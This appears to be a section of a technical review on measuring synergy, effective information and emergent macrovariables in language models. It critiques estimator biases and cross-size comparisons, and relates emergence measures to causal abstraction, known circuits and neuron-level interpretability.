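6. Report amounts in bits as well as ranks, together with the total information. A layer with 0.02 bits of synergy out of 0.03 and one with 0.4 out of 0.6 have the same share. Estimation bias could easily explain the first value, but is less likely to explain the second.

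The rotation, grouping and redundancy-function tests reuse the same recordings, so they take little compute compared with running the model. If time allows only one, it should be rotation for claims about residual-stream coordinates, regrouping for claims about averages and clusters, and a second redundancy function for any result that relies on MMI.

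## Comparing models of different sizes

The checks so far concern one network at a time. Researchers can also compare networks to ask whether larger models have more synergy or effective information (EI), and whether either changes when a new ability appears.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear only in larger models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half of the time, independently of the others, gets 3 per cent of the answers right. At 80 per cent per token it gets 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it gets 77 per cent. Steady improvement on tokens then looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. Krakauer and colleagues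 report that more continuous scores turned some of the jumps into gradual improvement, but that other researchers doubt how general this is.

An internal measure could help because it does not depend on how anyone scores the answers. Riedl and Rosas make this point in favour of synergy. If a model's heads began to combine information differently at the size where an ability appears, the jump would reflect a change in the network and not just in the score. But internal measures can also produce artificial jumps. For example, counting the head pairs whose synergy exceeds a threshold can make a gradual rise look sudden.

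### Information Emergence

Chen and colleagues presented their comparison of whole sequences with single tokens at the ACL conference in 2025, under the name Information Emergence. For block l and a sequence of T tokens, it is

E(l) = I(last token's vector before; after) − (1/T) Σ I(vector of token t alone before; after),

where "before" and "after" refer to the block. Because the formula subtracts the average over tokens and not the sum, it can be positive without any synergy. If a vector simply stored four independent tokens of 4 bits each, it would carry 16 bits, the average token would carry 4, and E would be 12.

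One experiment used lists of four different countries, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". With 25 countries to choose from, there are 303,600 such lists. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have higher Information Emergence, although the difference appears only late in the list.

| Countries so far | Possible lists | Maximum bits | GPT-2 Large (0.8B) | GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | Gemma (2.5B) | OpenLlama (3B) |
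|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.23 | 9.44 | 9.46 | 9.44 | 9.47 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.75 | 15.09 | 15.32 | 15.27 | 15.29 |
| 4 | 303,600 | 18.21 | 27.59 | 28.44 | 44.08 | 52.28 |

The third column is the base-2 logarithm of the second. It is the most information, in bits, that a vector computed from the list can carry, and the vectors carry exactly this much if a model gives different lists different vectors. The true value is therefore the same for all four models. The models differ clearly only in the last row, where every estimate exceeds the maximum by at least 9 bits. By definition, E should be 0 after one country, so the estimates are probably mutual information before the subtraction.

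The excess comes from the estimator. Chen and colleagues train a network to classify pairs of vectors as coming from the same list or from different lists. Early on, different lists can share the same countries, so some pairs from different lists are identical to pairs from the same list. After the fourth country no two lists are the same, so a large enough network can separate the two kinds of pair perfectly and its estimate has no upper limit. The network is also larger for models with wider vectors, and the vectors in the four models contain 1,280, 1,600, 2,048 and 3,200 numbers. The estimates in the last row follow the same order, so the size of the estimator may account for the apparent effect of model size.

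On ordinary text, GPT-2 XL's mutual information rises over the first tokens and levels off at about 17 to 18 bits. Chen and colleagues used 300,000 sequences, and log₂ 300,000 is 18.2, so the plateau probably reflects the sample size.

They also tested eight models with about 100 million to 20 billion parameters on one- and two-digit arithmetic. Information Emergence rose steeply between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and accuracy improved markedly at around 10 billion. This is the right kind of comparison for the dispute, but the models come from five families. The models change from GPT-2 to Gemma, OpenLlama and GPT-J over the range where the measure rises, so differences in training data or architecture could cause the rise.

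### Comparisons within a family

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, compared models from a single family, Pythia, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at successive checkpoints. They drew ten samples of 64 neurons per layer from each model. They treated strong weights as short distances and counted how many neurons lie within a given distance of each neuron. Their "degree of emergence" rises when the patterns in these counts become more varied and more regular than before training. It was low at every model size early in training, but later it increased roughly with the logarithm of model size.

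The single model family and equal samples make this a good design for a study of synergy to follow. But the measure uses only the weights, so it can't show how a model processes a particular task, and it measures neither synergy nor EI. The logarithmic rise is gradual, so it isn't evidence of a sudden change. Xiao and colleagues also left out the two smallest models, the ones most likely to contradict the trend, because the structure of these models had not become clearly more regular.

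Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured synergy in 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, treating the picture and the question as two sources and the model's answer as the target. They compared three sizes from each of five model families on tasks that depend heavily on combining the two inputs. Synergy's share of the information rose in nine of the ten steps from one size to the next, the exception being Qwen2.5-VL between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger gains in synergy tended to go with larger gains in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the ten steps.

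This is the most relevant evidence so far. Every model has the same two sources, so the number of units can't distort the comparison, and the redundancy function correctly returns zero for the two-bit copy. However, the result concerns how models use their inputs and does not show whether heads or neurons inside larger models are more synergistic. The pattern also did not hold when Xiu and colleagues followed the training of LLaVA-1.5. The 7-billion-parameter version gained more synergy, while the 13-billion version gained more information unique to the text.

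### What rescaling removes

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also studied models of several sizes, but they compared only the shape of the layer profile. Suppose the early, middle and late layers average 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01 bits of synergy in a small model, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 bits in a large one. Rescaling each profile to run from 0 to 1 turns both into 0, 1, 0, which removes the tenfold difference. Ranking the heads removes it at an earlier step, because multiplying every head's synergy by ten doesn't change their ranks.

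Raw amounts are also difficult to compare because the balance of synergy and redundancy depends on the total amount of information, as Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) show in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*. In their example, the target is half the sum of two correlated sources, plus noise. With a noise variance of 1, the sources carry 2 bits about the target, and under MMI, 56 per cent of this is synergy. With a noise variance of 100, they carry 0.10 bits, of which 26 per cent is synergy. The sources and their weights are the same in both cases. If activity in large models is more predictable, they could show a higher share of synergy for this reason alone.

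Riedl and Rosas recommend dividing by the total information or using ranks, with surrogates matched to each model. The example shows why dividing is not enough. Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems with the same total information as the real system and report where the real system's synergy falls among them. This comparison is fairer, but it also gives only a relative position, so a study should report the synergy in bits as well.

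*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses the token probabilities of three language models to decompose the information that two premises carry about an argument's claim. Redundancy was 5 to 38 times as high as for shuffled premises, and the contrast grew with model size. The paper also warns that this trend may only reflect differences in the models' base entropy.

### More heads and more pairs

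Pythia-70M has 48 attention heads and Pythia-12B has 1,440. Suppose that in both models each head has 1 bit of synergy with each of five partners and none with any other head.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 48 | 1,440 |
| Pairs of heads | 1,128 | 1,036,080 |
| Total synergy over pairs | 120 bits | 3,600 bits |
| Average synergy per pair | 0.106 bits | 0.0035 bits |
| Highest estimate if all pairs are independent noise | 3.3 standard deviations | 4.9 standard deviations |
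| Estimation bias that Ψ subtracts, with 100 independent samples | 0.35 bits | 10.4 bits |

Total synergy is 30 times higher in the larger model and average synergy is 30 times lower, although each head has the same number of partners in both models. An analyst could report that synergy rises or falls with size, depending on whether they use the total or the average. Any information the heads share lowers Ψ further.

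Drawing 48 heads at random from each model makes the maxima and the biases comparable, but it does not solve the problem with the average, because a sampled head in Pythia-12B would have on average only 0.16 of its five partners in the sample. A study should therefore also measure each head with its five strongest partners, using half of the data to choose the partners and the other half to take the measurement.

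The units also change with model size. A head's output has 64 numbers in Pythia-70M and 128 in Pythia-12B, and the norm of a vector with more entries tends to vary less relative to its average. For whole vectors, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) accounts for differences in width by estimating entropy within subspaces, so that models of different sizes can be compared on the same basis.

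### A study that could answer the question

Pythia is a suitable family because its models share training data and have public checkpoints. The task could be the one from the GPT-2 small study, in which a sentence mentions one of two names twice and the model must supply the other. A pilot test of behaviour alone should first confirm that some sizes or checkpoints fail the task and others succeed.

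1. **Score the ability in two ways.** One score counts right and wrong answers. The other is continuous, the difference between the log probabilities of the two names. If only the first score jumps, the scoring rule is the likely cause.

2. **Give every model the same prompts.** Five thousand sentences would do, with the first name correct in half of them. The analyst records the heads at the last token before the answer. Each prompt supplies one independent sample, so autocorrelation is not a problem.

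3. **Use a number that means the same at every size.** For each head, this could be how much its output directly favours the first name over the second. It misses heads that act only through later heads, so the analyst should repeat the analysis with the length of the output.

4. **Measure synergy about the correct name, in bits.** With eight bins per head and two possible answers, there are 128 combinations, or about 39 prompts for each. The bias is then around 0.01 bits or less in every model. A second redundancy function would show whether the result depends on MMI.

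5. **Compare with surrogates.** The analyst shuffles one head's values among prompts with the same correct answer. This keeps what each head reveals about the answer by itself and breaks the remaining link between the heads. Without this step, synergy would probably rise in any model that learns the task, because its heads would carry more information about the answer.

6. **Cross sizes with checkpoints.** Xiao and colleagues cite work by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who found that abilities depend on a model's training loss regardless of its size. A large model early in training can have the same loss as a small one at the end. Comparing such pairs separates the effect of size from that of how well a model predicts text.

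The prediction needs to specify in advance which way the measure will change and when. For example, Riedl and Rosas predict that during grokking, O-information should change from positive to negative as test accuracy jumps. A smooth drift with training accuracy would count against their prediction. Clauw and colleagues found that synergy peaked before their networks generalised and then fell. If an analyst could count either pattern as a success after seeing the data, the test would mean little.

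For the name task, one could predict that synergy above the surrogate level rises between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that succeeds. It should rise less on a control task that all the models can do, such as repeating a name.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Synergy and the continuous score both jump at the predicted point | Evidence that the ability comes with a change in how heads combine information |
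| Synergy and the continuous score rise gradually, and only right-or-wrong accuracy jumps | Evidence that the scoring rule produced the jump |
| Synergy rises just as much on the control task | A general effect of size or training, not specific to the ability |
| Models with equal loss have equal synergy, whatever their size | Synergy follows prediction quality, and size adds nothing |
| Synergy stays at the surrogate level while the ability appears | Evidence against the prediction for pairs of heads |

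The last result would not rule out synergy among three or more heads. Testing triples in samples of 48 heads would take 17,296 calculations per sample in every model, which is feasible. However, eight bins per head would give 1,024 combinations and require about eight times as many prompts as testing pairs.

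## Checking emergent variables against known features and circuits

A high emergence score does not show what a variable represents or whether the network uses it. Interpretability researchers study both questions directly, so an analyst can compare an emergent variable with the parts of the network that these researchers already understand.

Interpretability researchers usually describe a network in terms of features and circuits. Anthropic (2025) describes a feature as an interpretable building block of the model's computation, and a circuit as a process in which features interact. A feature may be a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a unit that a sparse autoencoder learns.

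Causal abstraction is a standard for judging explanations built from such parts. The explanation consists of a small causal model and a map from the network's activations to the model's variables. It is valid if setting a variable in the small model gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the network and then applying the map. For example, if a group of neurons is supposed to hold the sum of two numbers, changing the group from its state for 5 to its state for 8 should change the network's answer from 5 to 8.

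### Learning a macrovariable from data

McSharry and colleagues train a network, the encoder, to find a macrovariable V with the highest possible Ψ:

1. The encoder computes V from the units at two successive times.
2. One estimator network measures how much information V carries about its next value. A separate estimator for each unit measures how much that unit carries about the same value.
3. Training adjusts the encoder to raise the first amount and lower the sum of the others.

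The encoder can inflate Ψ by learning a V that is linked to single units in ways the estimators miss. McSharry and colleagues therefore update the estimators more often than the encoder. After training, they freeze the encoder, retrain the estimators and check that adjusted Ψ is positive.

The method was tested on rows of random bits with two built-in regularities. The parity of all bits except the last persisted with probability 0.99, and so did the last bit. Only the parity is emergent, with a Ψ of 0.919 bits. The method recovered this value, and a decoder could read the parity, but not the last bit, from the learned variable V. When training rewarded V only for predicting its own future value, V held the last bit instead of the parity.

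A second encoder, which had to find a variable independent of the first encoder's, learned the exclusive-or of the parity and the last bit. Nobody had designed this variable, but it persists 98 per cent of the time because both of its components do. Its Ψ is 0.86 bits.

The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose one neuron is active throughout French text and another throughout text about sport. The two properties are independent, each applies to half of all tokens, and each persists from one token to the next with probability 0.99. The variable "French or sport, but not both" then has a Ψ of 0.86 bits, even though it is not a natural concept and no later part of the network has to use it.

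In a test on the Game of Life, the encoder's input was a glider, a pattern that moves diagonally while cycling through four shapes. The learned variable had a positive adjusted Ψ. A classifier could identify the glider's shape from this variable 53 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, but could not identify the glider's position.

McSharry and colleagues also trained an ordinary recurrent network to predict the next row of bits. It learned the last bit but not the parity. This makes sense because the parity carries no information about any single bit of the next row, so it can't reduce the squared error. A network is likely to learn an emergent variable only if that variable helps with its task.

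The neural information squeezer, which searches for macrovariables with high effective information (EI), also learns an encoder. An invertible network transforms the micro-state, and the method keeps only some of the resulting numbers. A second network uses these to predict the next macro-state. One test system was an oscillating spring measured by two sensors with equal and opposite errors, so a good macrovariable has to combine the readings so that the errors cancel.

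### Prediction, intervention and closure

Ψ compares V with single units, so it can be high even when the full micro-state predicts V's future much better than V does. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that rule this out. Informational closure means that V predicts its own future as well as the micro-state does. Causal closure means that setting the macrovariables guarantees particular macro-level outcomes, whichever micro-state realises those variables. The paper uses software as its model because, when a program runs c = a + b, c depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

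Their third condition, computational closure, compares the simplest machines that could produce each level's behaviour. In these machines, called ε-machines, each state groups together all histories that lead to the same forecast. A macro level is computationally closed if merging states in the micro level's ε-machine can produce the macro level's ε-machine. McKenzie reports that Rosas, Geiger and colleagues showed that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both are stricter than computational closure.

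Three variables in rows of random bits show how closure and Ψ can disagree. The amounts are in bits.

| Variable | What it carries about its next value | What the full state carries about that value | Ψ | Informationally closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity that persists with probability 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | Yes |
| Parity that always persists if unit 1 is on, and with probability 0.8 if it is off | 0.531 | 0.639 | 0.531 | No |
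| A single unit that persists with probability 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | Yes |

The second variable also fails under intervention. Setting the parity to odd guarantees odd parity at the next step only if the chosen state has unit 1 on. The third variable could be a clear feature, but its Ψ is 0. A single unit can never have a positive Ψ, because the formula subtracts that unit's own information. A search for emergence will therefore miss any feature confined to one neuron. Riedl and Rosas likewise describe synergistic representations as strictly de-localised.

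Closure is not sufficient either. A variable that never changes predicts itself perfectly and has no use.

### Which criteria detect a wrong explanation

The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues covers ten systems, including a simulated gas, a predator–prey model, a 1970s microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. Causal-abstraction metrics were best at separating correct explanations from broken ones. Scores based on the information bottleneck showed high errors even for correct explanations.

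Six further experiments contained faults that were invisible on ordinary inputs or appeared only under particular interventions. The causal abstraction error, a new metric proposed by Méloux and colleagues, was the only metric that detected all six. A common alternative, which copies activations from one run into another and checks only the final output, detected two.

The new metric also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the output is a copy of A according to the explanation, but is really the exclusive-or of A and C, and C is 0 on every ordinary input. Only interventions that change C reveal the mistake. Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations, but rarer errors take more. If an explanation fails on one input in 15, about 43 random interventions give a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

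The benchmark does not include Ψ or EI among its metrics, so the evidence about them is indirect. Calculating Ψ from recordings involves no interventions. Calculating EI does, but EI averages over the micro-states in a group, whereas causal abstraction requires every micro-state in the group to give the same macro-level result. Because of this averaging, grouping seven states could raise EI in an earlier example even though one of them behaved differently from the rest.

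Causal abstraction tests a given map but, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, does not prevent someone from making the map complicated enough to pass. A learned encoder has this flexibility. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Anyone who learns a macrovariable should therefore train the same encoder on an untrained network and compare the results.

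### Learned macrostates in language models

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) learned macrovariables for language models by aiming for closure instead of a high emergence score. Their encoder compresses one middle layer's vectors for all tokens so far into a macrostate of 128 numbers. A second network predicts the next macrostate from the current one, and training reduces the prediction error.

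In every model and data set tested, these macrostates predicted their own future values better than raw activations, principal components or sparse autoencoder features predicted theirs. If a macrostate predicted its future almost perfectly, the activations could add little, as closure requires. But the comparison also favours variables that change slowly, and successive macrostates summarise almost the same text. A more direct test of closure would give the predictor both the macrostate and the activations, and measure how much adding the activations improves the prediction.

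The macrostates seem to have interpretable meanings. Ustaomeroglu and Qu recorded GPT-OSS-20B's macrostates on mathematics problems and sorted them into 64 clusters, then into 12 larger groups. Another language model named the groups from example passages. The groups corresponded to phases of problem solving, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking values.

They also changed the model's activations to move the macrostate towards a chosen cluster. When they moved it towards one labelled "known formula retrieval", the model summed the numbers from 1 to 11 with the formula n(n+1)/2 instead of adding them one by one. Moving it towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity had the expected effect on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 of 33 for steering with sparse autoencoder features.

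This is good evidence that the macrostates are connected to what the model does. Causal abstraction would also require the macro-level predictor to forecast correctly what follows each intervention. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not measure synergy, so their results don't show whether the macrostates are emergent in Rosas's sense.

A macrostate that predicts itself well also may not be the one an analyst needs. The unsupervised macrostates predicted sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false claim or pressure) better than chance, but macrostates trained with labels for the behaviour predicted it more accurately.

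### Modular addition as a test case

Modular addition is a good place to compare synergy with a circuit because researchers know how some networks do it. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the circuit in a small transformer. The network represents each input number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w. It then combines the two inputs through identities such as

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

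For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a+b−c)) at several frequencies w and adds the results. Each cosine is 1 when c is correct, and using several frequencies separates the correct answer from near misses. With a modulus of 97, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 at w = 2π/97, but only 0.27 at w = 40π/97.

Clauw and colleagues, who found a peak in synergy before generalisation, trained a different kind of network, with one hidden layer and no attention. To compare their synergistic clusters with the circuit, an analyst could proceed as follows:

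1. Record every hidden neuron on all 9,409 pairs of inputs and use Fourier analysis to find the frequency that explains most of its variation. If most neurons have one dominant frequency, the network probably uses a similar circuit.
2. Check whether the neurons in the most synergistic subset of clusters share frequencies more often than those in other subsets with the same number of clusters. Comparing them with randomly chosen neurons would be too easy a test, because neurons with similar activity end up in the same cluster and tend to share a frequency anyway.
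3. Copy the subset's activations from one sum into another. If the subset holds the sum, the network's answer should change accordingly. The same test on other subsets, and on all neurons of one frequency, provides a comparison.
4. Plot synergy and the strength of the main frequencies during the same training run. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit formed before test accuracy jumped, so a synergy peak that reflects the circuit should appear during that period.

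The match may be partial even if the network uses this circuit. Across all input pairs, neurons with different frequencies are almost uncorrelated, and the Gaussian copula estimator that Clauw and colleagues used relies on correlations. It should therefore detect synergy mainly among neurons that share a frequency and miss how the output combines frequencies. Using the correct answer as the target doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the exact value of sin(w(a+b)) at a single frequency already distinguishes all 97 answers. Any benefit from further frequencies therefore depends on the noise model.

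Clauw and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues, and object that finding circuits takes human effort, is specific to each task and ignores emergent interactions between components. They do not compare their own clusters with the circuit Nanda and colleagues found, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

The published description of a known circuit can also be too incomplete to check a measurement against. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for testing an explanation and gives a formal interpretation of a modular-arithmetic model, which could serve as the high-level model in the third step. It also points out gaps in the original description of the circuit that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. That description doesn't specify how the model combines the outputs of heads with the same function, or whether some heads pass on a name or its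 position. An analyst would need those details to judge whether a measured redundancy or synergy between these heads is correct.

### Readable neurons and synergy

Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs.

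Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings.

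Two studies published in November add experimental evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a language model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or a random one. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

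In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

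These results make MLP neurons more attractive as micro-units, but they do not imply that synergy is low. Each input of an exclusive-or gate can have a clear meaning even though only the pair determines the output. Someone who understands every neuron also still has many combinations to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

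A synergy result is easier to check when the analyst knows what each neuron responds to. If a neuron that responds to French and a neuron that responds to sport have high synergy about a later neuron, the analyst can test whether the later neuron responds to French text about sport. If the later neuron doesn't respond to any recognisable combination, the analyst can change the two earlier neurons separately and together to find out whether they affect it at all.

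The November results also reveal a possible problem with the usual estimators. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its observed values. A Gaussian copula estimator uses the ranks of all activations, so about 94 per cent of its data for each neuron come from the weak activations in between. Much of the measured synergy could therefore come from activity that has little effect on the model. An analyst can check this by sorting each neuron's activations into three bins (strongly negative, weak and strongly positive) and seeing whether the synergy remains.
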